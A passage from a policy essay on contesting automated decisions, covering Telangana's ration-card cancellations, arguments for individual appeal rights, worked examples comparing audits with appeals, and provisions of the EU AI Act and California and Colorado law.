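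In August, Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, described the Board as "established in law, absent in fact", although courts were already referring litigants to it. By November the IT ministry had opened a portal through which companies could apply to the Board for registration as consent managers, the intermediaries that will help people give and withdraw consent. An applicant must have a net worth of at least 20 million rupees and satisfy the Board that it has the technical and financial capacity. This is a system of pre-approval, but India has applied it to tools for managing consent rather than to software that makes decisions about people.

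### The state as a data fiduciary

Public bodies are data fiduciaries too, but the Act gives them more leeway. The central government can exempt any of them on grounds such as national security and public order. Even without an exemption, section 7 allows the state to reuse personal data when it decides on subsidies, benefits, licences and permits, and to draw on official databases that the government has notified for this purpose. The 2025 Rules set standards for such processing. But the right to correction in section 12 covers data that people have consented to have processed, so a family assessed from notified databases might have no statutory right to correct its records. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a constitutional challenge to the state's exemptions is waiting for a larger bench of judges.

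### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

Much had already gone wrong in the southern state of Telangana. In India a ration card entitles a poor household to subsidised food. From 2016 the state cancelled about 1.9 million of these cards, according to the order of the Supreme Court of India (2022), though press reports put the number as high as 2.1 million. It cancelled 163,000 in the city of Hyderabad alone, according to The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad cancelled ration cards from 2016 to be reverified*.

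The state used Samagra Vedika, a system run by Posidex Technologies that builds profiles of residents from government records. Officials considered 17 parameters before cancelling a card, and the state's reasons for cancelling included property tax and vehicle ownership. A household that owned a car looked too well off for subsidised food. To apply such a test, the software first has to match each car to its owner.

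*How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana*, a January 2024 investigation by The Reporters' Collective, told the story of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. Her husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw for a living, but the system had confused him with another man, Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Her case resembles Martin's, except that a family's food was at stake instead of a loan.

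The state cancelled the families' cards without a hearing. S. Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, petitioned the Telangana High Court on their behalf. The court dismissed the petition because the government had by then lifted the lockdown, in what the Supreme Court later called a "cryptic order". In April 2022 the Supreme Court told the state to send someone to check the household behind every cancelled card. It also told officials to deal quickly with any card holder who complained, as Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reported.

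According to the 2024 investigation, officials had processed 205,734 cases by July 2022 and found 15,471 households eligible, or about 7.5%. If the same rate held for all 1.9 million cards, the state wrongly cancelled around 143,000. The true figure could be well above or below this, since the cases were not a random sample and the officials who checked them worked for the state that had made the mistakes.

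Asking each cardholder one question before cancelling the card would have caught the mistake about Bee's husband. She knew he had never owned a car, while nobody in the office had a reason to doubt the match. A check on the system would probably have found the problem too. At an error rate of 7.5%, an official who visited 400 flagged households before the state cancelled any cards would have found about 30 that were entitled to them. Telangana did neither, so the episode can't show which safeguard works better. It does show that the courts are a slow substitute for both. The Supreme Court's order came about six years after the cancellations began, and only because an activist brought a case for everyone. Bee and at least four other women also went to the High Court. In November 2023 it found two of the petitioners eligible, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards.

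The litigation did not remove the software either. In early 2024 the state was inviting applications for new ration cards and processing them with the same technology, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

The 2023 Act still gives a family no right to notice or a hearing before it loses its card. From May 2027 the Act will impose a duty of accuracy on Telangana's food department, unless the central government exempts it. The department will have to assess and audit its software only if the central government designates the department as significant. The News Minute reported that the petitioners' lawyer relied on the state's failure to hear the card holders. That argument rests on general principles of fairness that bind public bodies, but a private lender in India owes its applicants no such hearing.

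## The case for a right to contest each decision

A hearing before Telangana cancelled the ration cards could have caught the software's mistake in confusing Bismillah Bee's husband with a car owner. A family that did own a car, and had no claim to subsidised food, could still have expected the state to explain its decision before the food stopped. Judges and journalists could also have used the records of a few thousand hearings to see how often the software confused one man with another.

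Defenders of a right to contest automated decisions also appeal to accuracy, dignity and the control of power. These arguments are independent. If software never made mistakes, the accuracy argument would fail, but the family with the car would still have no explanation.

### Facts that only the affected person has

The argument from accuracy dates back to the first large government databases. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set up a committee on computerised records. According to *Contestability and Law*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, the committee's report recommended a right to correct inaccurate entries and became the foundation of later American privacy law.

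Freiesleben and colleagues make the argument more exact by comparing the lender's actual decision, d̂(x̃), with two standards. Let y be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The "normatively correct" decision is d* = y, which is to lend to everyone who would repay and to nobody else. The lender can't observe y in advance, so the best it can do is the "epistemically correct" decision d(x), which approves an applicant if p(x), the true probability of repayment for people with her data, is above the threshold τ. A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x).

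If the model is sound, Martin's refusal is epistemically contestable, because her true data put her above the threshold. Whether it is normatively contestable depends on whether she would have repaid, and even with a 91% chance of repaying, she might not have. She can prove that the court judgment isn't hers, but not that she would have repaid.

"Correct" here means correct by the lender's own principles. This helps Martin, who can hold the lender to its rule without having to persuade anyone that the rule is fair, but it doesn't help an applicant who thinks the rule is unjust.

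Sometimes the file is accurate and the model is sound, but both leave something out. In the earlier example, a lender with an 80% threshold refuses a hundred applicants who each have a 75% chance of repaying. Suppose half of them have just signed a permanent job contract, which the form didn't ask about, and these fifty have a 90% chance of repaying while the rest have 60%. If the fifty can send in their contracts, the lender approves them. Wrong refusals then fall from about 75 to about 30, and about five of the fifty default.

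Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence", and offer a theorem that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The theorem counts a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally bad, so it is only guaranteed to hold for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender with an 80% threshold approves 200 applicants who each have an 85% chance of repaying, and 30 default. New evidence then splits them into a hundred at 95% and a hundred at 75%. The lender now refuses the second hundred, 75 of whom would have repaid, and five of the first hundred default, so it makes 80 mistakes instead of 30. However, a lender that sets its threshold at 80% is treating one default as four times as bad as one lost customer. With defaults weighted that way, the total falls from 120 to 95. More evidence makes the lender better off by its own standard, although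 it may not reduce the number of mistakes.

In public benefits cases, there is also a legal reason to hear such evidence. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* gives the example of a disability benefit whose legal test is "medical necessity". The software's factors are one way to show that an applicant meets this test, but not the only way, so applicants must be able to present other relevant factors to the person reviewing the decision.

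No test before launch could have included the applicants' job contracts, because nobody had signed them yet. A regulator could require the lender to add a question about contracts to its form, which would fix that omission for everyone. But next year's applicants will have other facts that the form doesn't ask about.

### When "you would have been accepted if..." is a ground for a challenge

Institutions often explain a refusal with a counterfactual, a statement of what would have changed the result. Huang and Grote ask when such a statement gives someone grounds to demand that the institution revoke its decision. They require only enough evidence to start a review, so the counterfactual need not prove the decision wrong.

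In one of their examples, hiring software turns down a man called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience. He would also have got the job if he had been white and his application had otherwise been the same. They argue that Kenji may rely on the second statement, even though it involves a bigger change by the software's measure, because there is no neutral way to measure which of two applications is more like his. On their account, a counterfactual supports a challenge if it changes a feature that the institution is not allowed to use and the result depends on that feature robustly enough to justify a review. The year of experience fails this test because employers may lawfully care about experience, though it is useful advice for Kenji's next application.

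Other cases take more steps to contest. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers that used a personality test, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. He would also have to show that his disorder lowered his score but did not affect his work. Behm had job reports to support the claim about his work. Another applicant with the same score and worse reports might fail with the same counterfactual.

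An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones. Checking each characteristic separately is not enough either, because software might reject a black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man. Two yes-or-no characteristics produce three combinations of changes to check, and ten produce 1,023. Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, would therefore let applicants test a limited number of changes on the model. The limit matters because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer other people's data.

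A counterfactual is much less useful if the fault lies outside the model. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. Aisha earns 4,000 euros a month and pays 1,200, or 30%. The bank's file still lists a car loan she has paid off, at 600 a month, so the software calculates 45% and correctly applies the rule to the wrong number. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio of 40%, she can calculate her own ratio and spot the mistake. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that she would have qualified if she had earned 500 more a month, and she might then ask for a raise instead of checking its records.

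The bank could more simply show Aisha her file and ask whether it is correct. Once she proves that she no longer has the loan, the bank has little basis for rejecting her challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues show that a decision is epistemically contestable if the model is correct and the true data reverse its answer. The bank could deny that her decision is contestable only by casting doubt on its own model.

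Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic about counterfactuals than Huang and Grote are. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns 30,000 euros but would have approved her at 30,100. Applicants that similar should normally get the same decision, so one of the two decisions looks wrong, but the wrong one might be the approval. The counterfactual shows only that there is an error "somewhere" near her case, which is not enough to justify overturning her refusal. Some sharp cutoffs are also legitimate, such as a lender's minimum age of 18. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside and ask what would justify a reversal, while Huang and Grote's best cases involve discrimination and a request for review.

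Freiesleben and colleagues also propose that lenders tell applicants how much equally good models disagree about their case. A lender could train a hundred models on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. If 60 models refuse an applicant and 40 approve her, at least 40 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Her refusal may still be correct, but it depended partly on luck. The lender could measure this disagreement on past applicants before launch, so a regulator could require it to send such cases to a person from the start.

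### Reasons owed to someone rightly refused

If the debt is Martin's after all and the lender was right to refuse her, the argument from accuracy gives her no grounds to contest the refusal, since a review would only confirm it. Under the argument from dignity, the lender still owes her its reasons and a chance to reply.

Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, examine contestation in courts that use AI to assist judges. On a utilitarian view, people should be able to challenge decisions so that errors can be corrected. Dignitarian theories hold that a procedure should treat people as rational agents who can understand and answer the reasons for a decision, whether or not the outcome changes. Relational theories also value the procedure for its own sake, but stress people's standing in their relationships with others and with institutions. Metikoš and van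 Domselaar lean towards the relational approach because they think it could best protect people's ability to contest decisions in practice.

The choice of theory affects what an institution has to disclose. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can explain how it analyses cases in general but not how it reached a particular prediction. Brazil's INACIA, which sorts cases for judicial review, states its reasons for each one. A licensing authority could check a general explanation in advance, but it couldn't check the explanation of a particular decision until someone had made that decision. If the purpose is to respect the person refused, a general explanation seems inadequate, and so does a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the software did. A false reason would also lead her to contest the wrong thing.

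Some philosophers whom Huang and Grote discuss object that this holds software to a double standard, because service industries have never explained their decisions so fully. The objection has force for insurers or landlords who never gave reasons. It is weaker in lending, because American law has since the 1970s required lenders to state their reasons for refusing credit.

Another objection is that people might be better off giving up the right in return for faster or more accurate decisions. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) replies that nobody should induce vulnerable people to surrender basic rights, even if they would be "better off" according to some versions of utilitarianism. That reply is convincing when a state cuts off food or housing, but it seems less so for a small loan, when the applicant can go to another lender and might well prefer an answer within seconds.

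A related argument concerns what people will accept. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its holders exercise it rightfully. He argues that good performance alone does not produce this belief. Social media companies made it far easier for people to reach an audience, yet still faced a crisis of trust over who had authorised them to set the rules. Abiri relies on procedural justice research, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, which finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority hears them out and gives reasons they can understand.

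The evidence on algorithms is less encouraging. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that studies have found processes for contesting algorithmic decisions did not improve people's view of the system's legitimacy, or their sense of having a voice and some influence. They suspect that designers had not asked what the people affected needed.

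Researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and who varied in how much they knew about AI. Each considered a scenario in which a system designed for the city of Amsterdam flagged their home as a possible illegal holiday rental. Participants wanted to work out with officials what the result meant, to get support in making their case, including from others in the same position, and to know who was responsible for the decision. A web form would provide none of these. The interviews don't show whether meeting these requests would make people see the decision as fairer.

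These results weaken the claim that an appeal process will win public acceptance. They do not weaken the argument from dignity, because a lender can owe Martin its reasons even if hearing them does not make her feel better. A rise in satisfaction would not prove much either, since an appeal button that reassured people without changing any decisions would also raise it.

### A record that courts and the public can use

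The third argument concerns what an institution can do unobserved. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), an influential early work, Danielle Citron described how automation had weakened Americans' protections against government agencies. The No Fly programme labelled people as terrorists without telling them. Child support systems identified the wrong parents, some of whom lost court cases by default because nobody had notified them. Benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step. When people did get a hearing, the officer often assumed that the computer was right.

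Citron also found that programmers unintentionally changed the substance of legal rules when they translated them into code, as happened with Colorado's benefits system. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and let the public comment on it, but the public gets no chance to comment on the code. A claimant who demands to know which rule the agency applied to her may be the first outsider to discover that it differs from the published one.

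According to Citron, the legal test for how much procedure people are due makes it harder to contest automated decisions. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the individual's interest and the likely reduction in errors against the cost to the government. Suppose a claimant has lost $3,000 in benefits, and an expert would charge $50,000 to work out how the software reaches its decisions. The court will probably refuse to pay for the expert. But if the same fault has affected 400 claimants, $1.2 million is at stake. The test weighs the full cost of examining the software against the benefit to one claimant, although the findings would help all of them.

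A challenge brought over a personal loss can also expose a fault in how the state adopted its method. When Arkansas introduced a new way of allocating home care to disabled people, recipients who had lost hours of care sued. According to Columbia University's slides, the court found that the state had introduced the method without proper notice, in breach of its rulemaking requirements.

An institution can prevent this by settling quietly. If Martin's lender reverses its refusal the day she complains and tells nobody, she gets her loan but her case never enters the record. A company can also refuse disclosure. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) notes that broad claims of trade secrecy and confidentiality protect these systems, on top of their technical complexity. The argument from power therefore supports more than a private complaints desk. Abiri wants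 published timelines, access to the system for reviewers, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the result.

Mandatory audits could also create a public record, and a more systematic one. But the institution or its regulator decides what an audit examines, while anyone the system has refused can challenge it over something that neither thought to check. Citron, one of the best-known defenders of due process, considered individual hearings insufficient and accepted part of Mashaw's remedy. She proposed an inquisitorial form of quality control that could "partially replace" the adversarial hearings that automation had made ineffective.

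### Four ways to design the right

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They note that American proposals have focused on impact assessments and audits, and they want this right added to those measures.

They compare existing procedures by two questions. One is whether the law spells out the procedure in advance, which they call a contestation rule, or only declares that people may contest and leaves the details to others, which they call a contestation standard. The other question is whether the law provides only a process or also specifies grounds on which a challenge should succeed. Kaminski and Urban's four case studies illustrate the possibilities:

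| | Process only | Process and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | US copyright takedowns: a user whose post a platform has removed can send a counter-notice, and the platform restores the post within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues | US credit card billing: the customer has 60 days to dispute a charge, the card company has fixed deadlines to answer, and the statute lists the kinds of error |
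| Standard | Article 22 of the GDPR: a person may contest certain automated decisions, but the article does not say how or on what grounds | The EU's "right to be forgotten": a person can have search results removed on certain grounds, and the search engine works out the procedure |

Under a law like the one on credit card bills, Martin would know her own deadline and the lender's, and the law could list a record that belongs to someone else as an error. A standard adapts better to systems that lawmakers did not foresee, but it lets the institution that made the decision design the procedure for challenging it. Colorado's new law combines the two approaches. It sets a fixed deadline for explanations but requires human review only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

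*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises Kaminski and Urban's requirements for a real right to contest: meaningful notice and an explanation, a chance of human review and a process for correcting wrong results. It also describes a model by Lyons and colleagues, in which the institution tells the person about the decision, tells her that she can contest it, and explains it. She then needs a way to start a challenge, which must trigger a review. The policy behind the procedure has to settle what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review applies.

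If any step is missing, the rest are of little use. Bee could not have contested a data match she didn't know about. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, by Dignum, Michael and colleagues, stresses that explaining a decision is not the same as letting someone contest it.

Martin would also need her file, permission to submit new evidence and perhaps an expert. Huang and Grote illustrate the need for expertise with Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the prediction is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. To challenge the prediction, he has to know all this and see that it matters. Huang and Grote propose publicly provided case workers, who would know the model and earlier disputes and could suggest what to ask. They acknowledge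 that this would be expensive and leave open how much spending would be reasonable.

The burden of proof also matters. Huang and Grote leave it to the applicant to find the error, whereas *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* calls for the system's operator to show that the decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. Placing the burden on the operator is better for someone like Martin, since the lender holds the file and can compare the addresses in minutes.

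### Whether a second look makes decisions worse

Huq doubts that a human decides better than a well-calibrated machine, including on appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that adding human review, even to a simple algorithm, tends to produce more mistakes. Appeals may also raise the error rate if the people who bring them are unrepresentative, for instance if mainly wealthy parents object.

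Appeals can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 300 appeal, including 30 of those it wrongly refused. A reviewer who reassesses each file and judges four in five correctly will reverse 24 of the 30 wrong refusals, but also 54 of the 270 correct ones. The total number of mistakes rises from 100 to 130.

Now suppose the reviewer may reverse a refusal only if the applicant shows that the file is wrong or leaves out a relevant fact. The reviewer might then reverse 15 of the wrong refusals and three of the correct ones, leaving 88 mistakes. This reviewer has information that the software lacked, while the first reviewer only had a different opinion of the same information. How reviewers perform in practice is an empirical question, but the objection is much stronger against reviews that only give a second opinion than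 against reviews that consider new facts.

Huq's objection therefore mainly answers the argument from accuracy, and only the version that assumes human judgment is more reliable than the model's. Aisha does not need a person to judge whether she will repay, because the bank could delete the car loan from her file and run the same software again. The argument from dignity also still holds if it is an argument for reasons and a hearing rather than for a human decision-maker. Huq does dispute that human decisions show more respect, but a lender can explain its decision and listen to a reply while leaving the final calculation to a machine.

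The argument from power still holds, because it does not depend on the reviewer being more accurate than the software. Huq's alternative, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, also relies on it to some extent, since a court can enforce that right only if somebody brings a claim. Catherine Taylor could not have sued over the false record that made her lose out on housing assistance until someone told her it existed.

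## The case for requiring both

The core argument for requiring both safeguards is that someone like Catherine Taylor knows things about her own case that an auditor doesn't, while an auditor can see a pattern that she can't. The best-known version is law professor Margot Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019). Kaminski, who with Jennifer Urban later defended a right to contest AI decisions, sorts the reasons for regulating automated decisions into three kinds of concern. Instrumental concerns are about consequences such as error and bias. Dignitary concerns are about treating people as objects, or only as members of a category. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind a decision is legitimate.

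Technical requirements, audits and oversight boards can address the instrumental concerns. Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the other two. One of her examples is a driver who is speeding on the way to the hospital. A person judging the case can widen the question to include the emergency, but a machine may not treat it as relevant.

Kaminski therefore pairs individual due process rights with "collaborative governance", in which regulators and companies work out together how a company should control its systems. This lets the regulator use what the company knows, but the two can easily end up settling matters in private. Kaminski expects the arrangement to fail unless the public and the people affected can hold both to account.

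Kaminski reads the GDPR as a flawed binary system of this kind. She thinks an impact assessment should be a conversation between the company, the regulator and outsiders, but under the GDPR companies mostly conduct it internally. Individual rights to information then also have to make up for the missing outside scrutiny. Like Pasquale, she looks to campaign groups and journalists to combine many people's answers, though she expects this to be slow and expensive. She also accepts that the two halves of the system will sometimes conflict. For example, a company may tell a regulator less about its model's faults if it expects applicants to use the information against it.

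### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses software to decide 100,000 people's claims a year. The software wrongly refuses 2% of them, except among 200 foster carers, where it wrongly refuses 30%. It counts the carers' fostering allowance as wages, which puts many of them over the income limit. That makes 1,996 errors among the other 99,800 people and 60 among the carers, an overall rate of 2.06%.

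An auditor who checks 1,000 decisions at random will find about 20 errors and correctly report that the software is wrong about 2% of the time. The sample will include about two foster carers on average, with roughly a one in seven chance of including none. The auditor could check more carers' files, but would first have to learn that fostering matters.

Appeals correct few errors. If 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal and 80% of them win, the office corrects about 82 errors and leaves about 1,970 uncorrected. Real appeal rates vary widely between schemes. If a check before launch had cut the general error rate from 4% to 2%, it would have spared about 2,000 people a wrong decision, about 24 times as many as the appeals helped.

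| | Wrong refusals | Corrected on appeal | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 4,052 | 0 | 4,052 |
| Appeals only | 4,052 | 162 | 3,890 |
| Prior check only | 2,056 | 0 | 2,056 |
| Both | 2,056 | 82 | 1,974 |

The table makes appeals look barely worth adding to a good prior check because it assumes that nobody learns anything from them. About three of the 60 carers will appeal, and each will complain that the office counted her fostering allowance as pay. Any other 200 people would send an average of 0.2 justified appeals a year. The office deals with 500 groups of that size, so chance alone would produce a cluster of three in one of them about every other year. Three appeals giving the same reason are harder to put down to chance. If the auditor pulls 50 carers' files, about 15 will contain a wrong refusal, instead of the usual one. The office can then rewrite the rule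 and reopen all 60 cases.

So most of the benefit of having both comes from passing information between them, and it disappears if the appeals staff never talk to the auditor. Lawfare likewise argues that challenging one government decision can uncover systemic errors and save money later. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which uses Australian administrative law as a model for contesting algorithms, describes how individual reviews provide redress while a separate ombudsman can investigate systemic problems that no single case would reveal.

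Appeals also reveal only one kind of error. Suppose the software wrongly grants benefits to another 1,000 people. None of them will appeal, so an office that learned only from appeals would conclude that its software was too strict and never too generous. A random audit of 1,000 decisions would find about ten of these cases. Some of the people affected would be better off if the office found the mistake early, since it may later demand the money back.

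### Challenges by groups

A foster carers' association would probably have spotted the problem with the allowance on the first day. Several writers think the usual scheme misses this kind of knowledge, because institutions check their own systems and individuals contest decisions about themselves. They want unions, associations and other groups to be allowed to take part.

Viljoen (2021) argues that data collection does harm partly by creating unequal relations between people, and would therefore shift the emphasis from individual rights to democratic institutions for governing data. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* illustrates the limits of acting alone with the case of David Carroll, an American professor who tried to get his data from the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He believed that learning what the company had done with his data would shed light on the effects on democracy.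 When the company went into liquidation, he challenged the process in court, but he lost his appeal.

A group can share legal costs, so a lawyer who costs too much for one foster carer may be worth hiring for all 60, as with the expert in Citron's account of *Mathews v. Eldridge*. A group can also compare its members' results and continue its challenge after the institution has settled with one of them. In 2020, campaign groups and a trade union federation persuaded a Dutch court to stop SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud.

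Psyche proposes a systemic right of appeal, under which appeals would examine how a tool performs overall and how its errors are distributed. This would also address the worry that individual appeals mostly help people already well off. Its example is MiDAS, Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud, which may have had a high error rate by design.

Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, see both data privacy law and the new law on AI moving towards participation by affected groups. European law already provides for some of this. Under the AI Act, an employer must inform workers' representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, but does not need their agreement. Any person or organisation, including an association, can complain to the authority that supervises the market. The Representative Actions Directive also covers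 the Act, so approved bodies such as consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many people to stop a practice or get them compensation.

The directive protects consumers in their dealings with traders, so it could help people refused loans because their lender matched court records by name alone. It would not cover the foster carers, who deal with the state, or a rejected job applicant. Groups also have to exist before they can act. Foster carers may have an association, but the people a model marks down for moving house twice in a year do not, and they may never find out what they have in common. Even if a group defeated a rule, its members would not each learn the reasons for their own refusals, so Kaminski's dignitary concern would remain partly unanswered.

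### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act contains both safeguards, but its provisions for individual contestation are much more limited. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that the Act is built on Europe's product safety regime for goods such as toys and lifts. A toy with a loose part is dangerous to any child, so the regulator doesn't need to hear from each buyer. But a credit model that is sound for most applicants can still be wrong about a particular one, who then needs a way to contest the decision.

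The system is checked through a conformity assessment, which the provider mostly carries out itself. Under Article 82, included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an authority that finds a compliant system still puts fundamental rights at risk must make the company correct it. The provider must also repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

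Article 27 requires an impact assessment from only some of the organisations that use high-risk systems. These are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants with high-risk software doesn't have to do one. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, the risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The organisation therefore has to think about complaints before it makes any decisions with the system, which links the two safeguards.

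Article 27 of the AI Act does not require the organisation to consult the people affected. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025), a report written for a Spanish consumer federation and a coalition of 17 organisations, calls for those people to participate. In the worked example, one meeting with foster carers might have prevented 60 wrong refusals.

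Under Article 86, someone seriously harmed by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This covers decisions that a person made with the software's help, so in that respect it is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. But it gives no right to a review, to submit evidence or to have the decision changed. Martin would learn that a court judgment had counted against her, but would need some other law to make the lender look again. If she complained to the market authority, it would have to consider her complaint in its supervision, but the Act does not oblige it to rule on her loan.

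Oxford Law Blogs (2025) concludes that the Act offers no separate review in which an individual right could defeat a system that has passed its technical audit. Mike (2026) finds that explanations under Article 22 are necessary for contesting a decision, but not enough without real human oversight, a right to challenge and impact assessments.

The 2026 amendment delays the duties on providers and users of listed systems, including the Article 27 assessment, until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

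The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly. On the most natural reading, a lender whose software dates from before December 2027 owes Martin no explanation under the Act, and may not owe her one for years if it makes no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

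A loan applicant doesn't need a technical standard to ask why a lender refused her. But the Act attaches her right to an explanation to the same category of systems as the provider's duties and gives both the same exemption, so delays to the duties also delay the right. Legislators who want both safeguards could avoid this by giving the right to an explanation its own start date.

### California and Colorado

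California put both safeguards into one set of regulations. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* states that the regulations require businesses to carry out risk assessments and give consumers access and opt-out rights over automated decision-making. The duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*.

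The National Law Review notes that a firm can avoid offering the opt-out in several ways, including by letting people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can reverse the decision. This replaces one individual right with another and leaves the risk assessment in place. Martin would probably do better with the appeal. If she opted out in advance, an employee would see the same judgment in her credit report, but on appeal she could show that the judgment belongs to someone else.

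A separate exception covers hiring and admissions. It mainly requires that the employer or college use the tool only to assess how well applicants would perform, and that the tool work for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. If the tool qualifies, applicants have no right to opt out and need not be offered an appeal instead. This is weak replacement on a small scale, and the employer or college is the first to judge whether its own tool qualifies.

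Colorado's 2024 act also combined the two. It imposed a duty of care and required impact assessments, and it let people refused by a high-risk system correct their data and appeal. The act never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it from February to 30 June 2026 when a federal lawsuit challenged it. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phillip Weiser said he would not enforce the act over the summer while its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, was pending.

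Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, also seen in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own. A bipartisan committee recommended the new version, which keeps the individual's rights but drops the preventive duties. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The law is due to start in January 2027, but a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

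Cost may help explain which half survived. A firm has to assess every system it uses but review only the decisions that people contest. If 5% of people appeal when they are wrongly refused, the duty to review is much cheaper, but for the same reason it prevents far fewer errors.

### Whether two weak safeguards excuse each other

Critics of combining pre-approval with individual contestation fear that a regulator may approve a mediocre system because people can appeal its decisions, and that a reviewer may uphold those decisions with little scrutiny because the regulator approved the system.

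Suppose the regulator in the worked example, reassured by the right to appeal, lets the benefits office launch its software with a general error rate of 4% instead of insisting on 2%. About 3,890 wrong refusals would then stand after appeals, compared with 2,056 under the 2% limit even if nobody could appeal. A rise in the general rate from 2% to about 2.09% would be enough to cancel out the benefit of the 82 successful appeals. Deference by reviewers does less damage in this example, but only because appeals corrected few errors to begin with. If it cut the appellants' success rate from 80% to 20%, the office would correct about 21 errors instead of 82.

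*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes a similar case, in which one safeguard was used in place of another. An expert group advising the EU on AI named no uses that should be banned outright and instead described human oversight as the essential principle for protecting rights, despite little evidence that it reliably protects anyone. The paper is about people who supervise algorithms, but reviewers who hear appeals may have the same weaknesses.

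Lawmakers can meet this objection by forbidding each safeguard from counting towards the other. The benefits office would have to prove its error rate before any corrections on appeal, and a reviewer could not treat approval of the software as evidence that it was right about a particular person. Colorado's rule that a reviewer must not default to the system's output partly does this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* would also require an agency that relies on human oversight to show first that the oversight improves outcomes. To apply this to appeals, an office could give its reviewers files with known answers and publish how many they got right.

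The two safeguards can also improve each other if the law connects them. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* treats the impact assessment as the link between individual rights and control of the whole system. For instance, the law could require an office to update its assessment whenever appeals from one group rose well above the average. This requirement would have brought the foster carers' problem to light.

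Defenders of both can also point out that giving up one safeguard doesn't guarantee a stronger version of the other. India left out the right to object because of its accountability framework, which Parliament then weakened. Colorado is a more mixed case, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes the consumer rights in the new law as enhanced. But those rights would have to prevent a great many errors to make up for the assessments the state dropped.

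The reply is weakest on the regulator's leniency, which is hard to detect. An official comparing two similar systems may unknowingly be slightly more lenient toward the one with an appeals process, and in the example a difference of 0.09 percentage points would be enough to do harm. Lawmakers could make such leniency harder by requiring the regulator to publish the maximum error rate it will accept before any company applies.

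## Licences, and whether approval may bar a later claim

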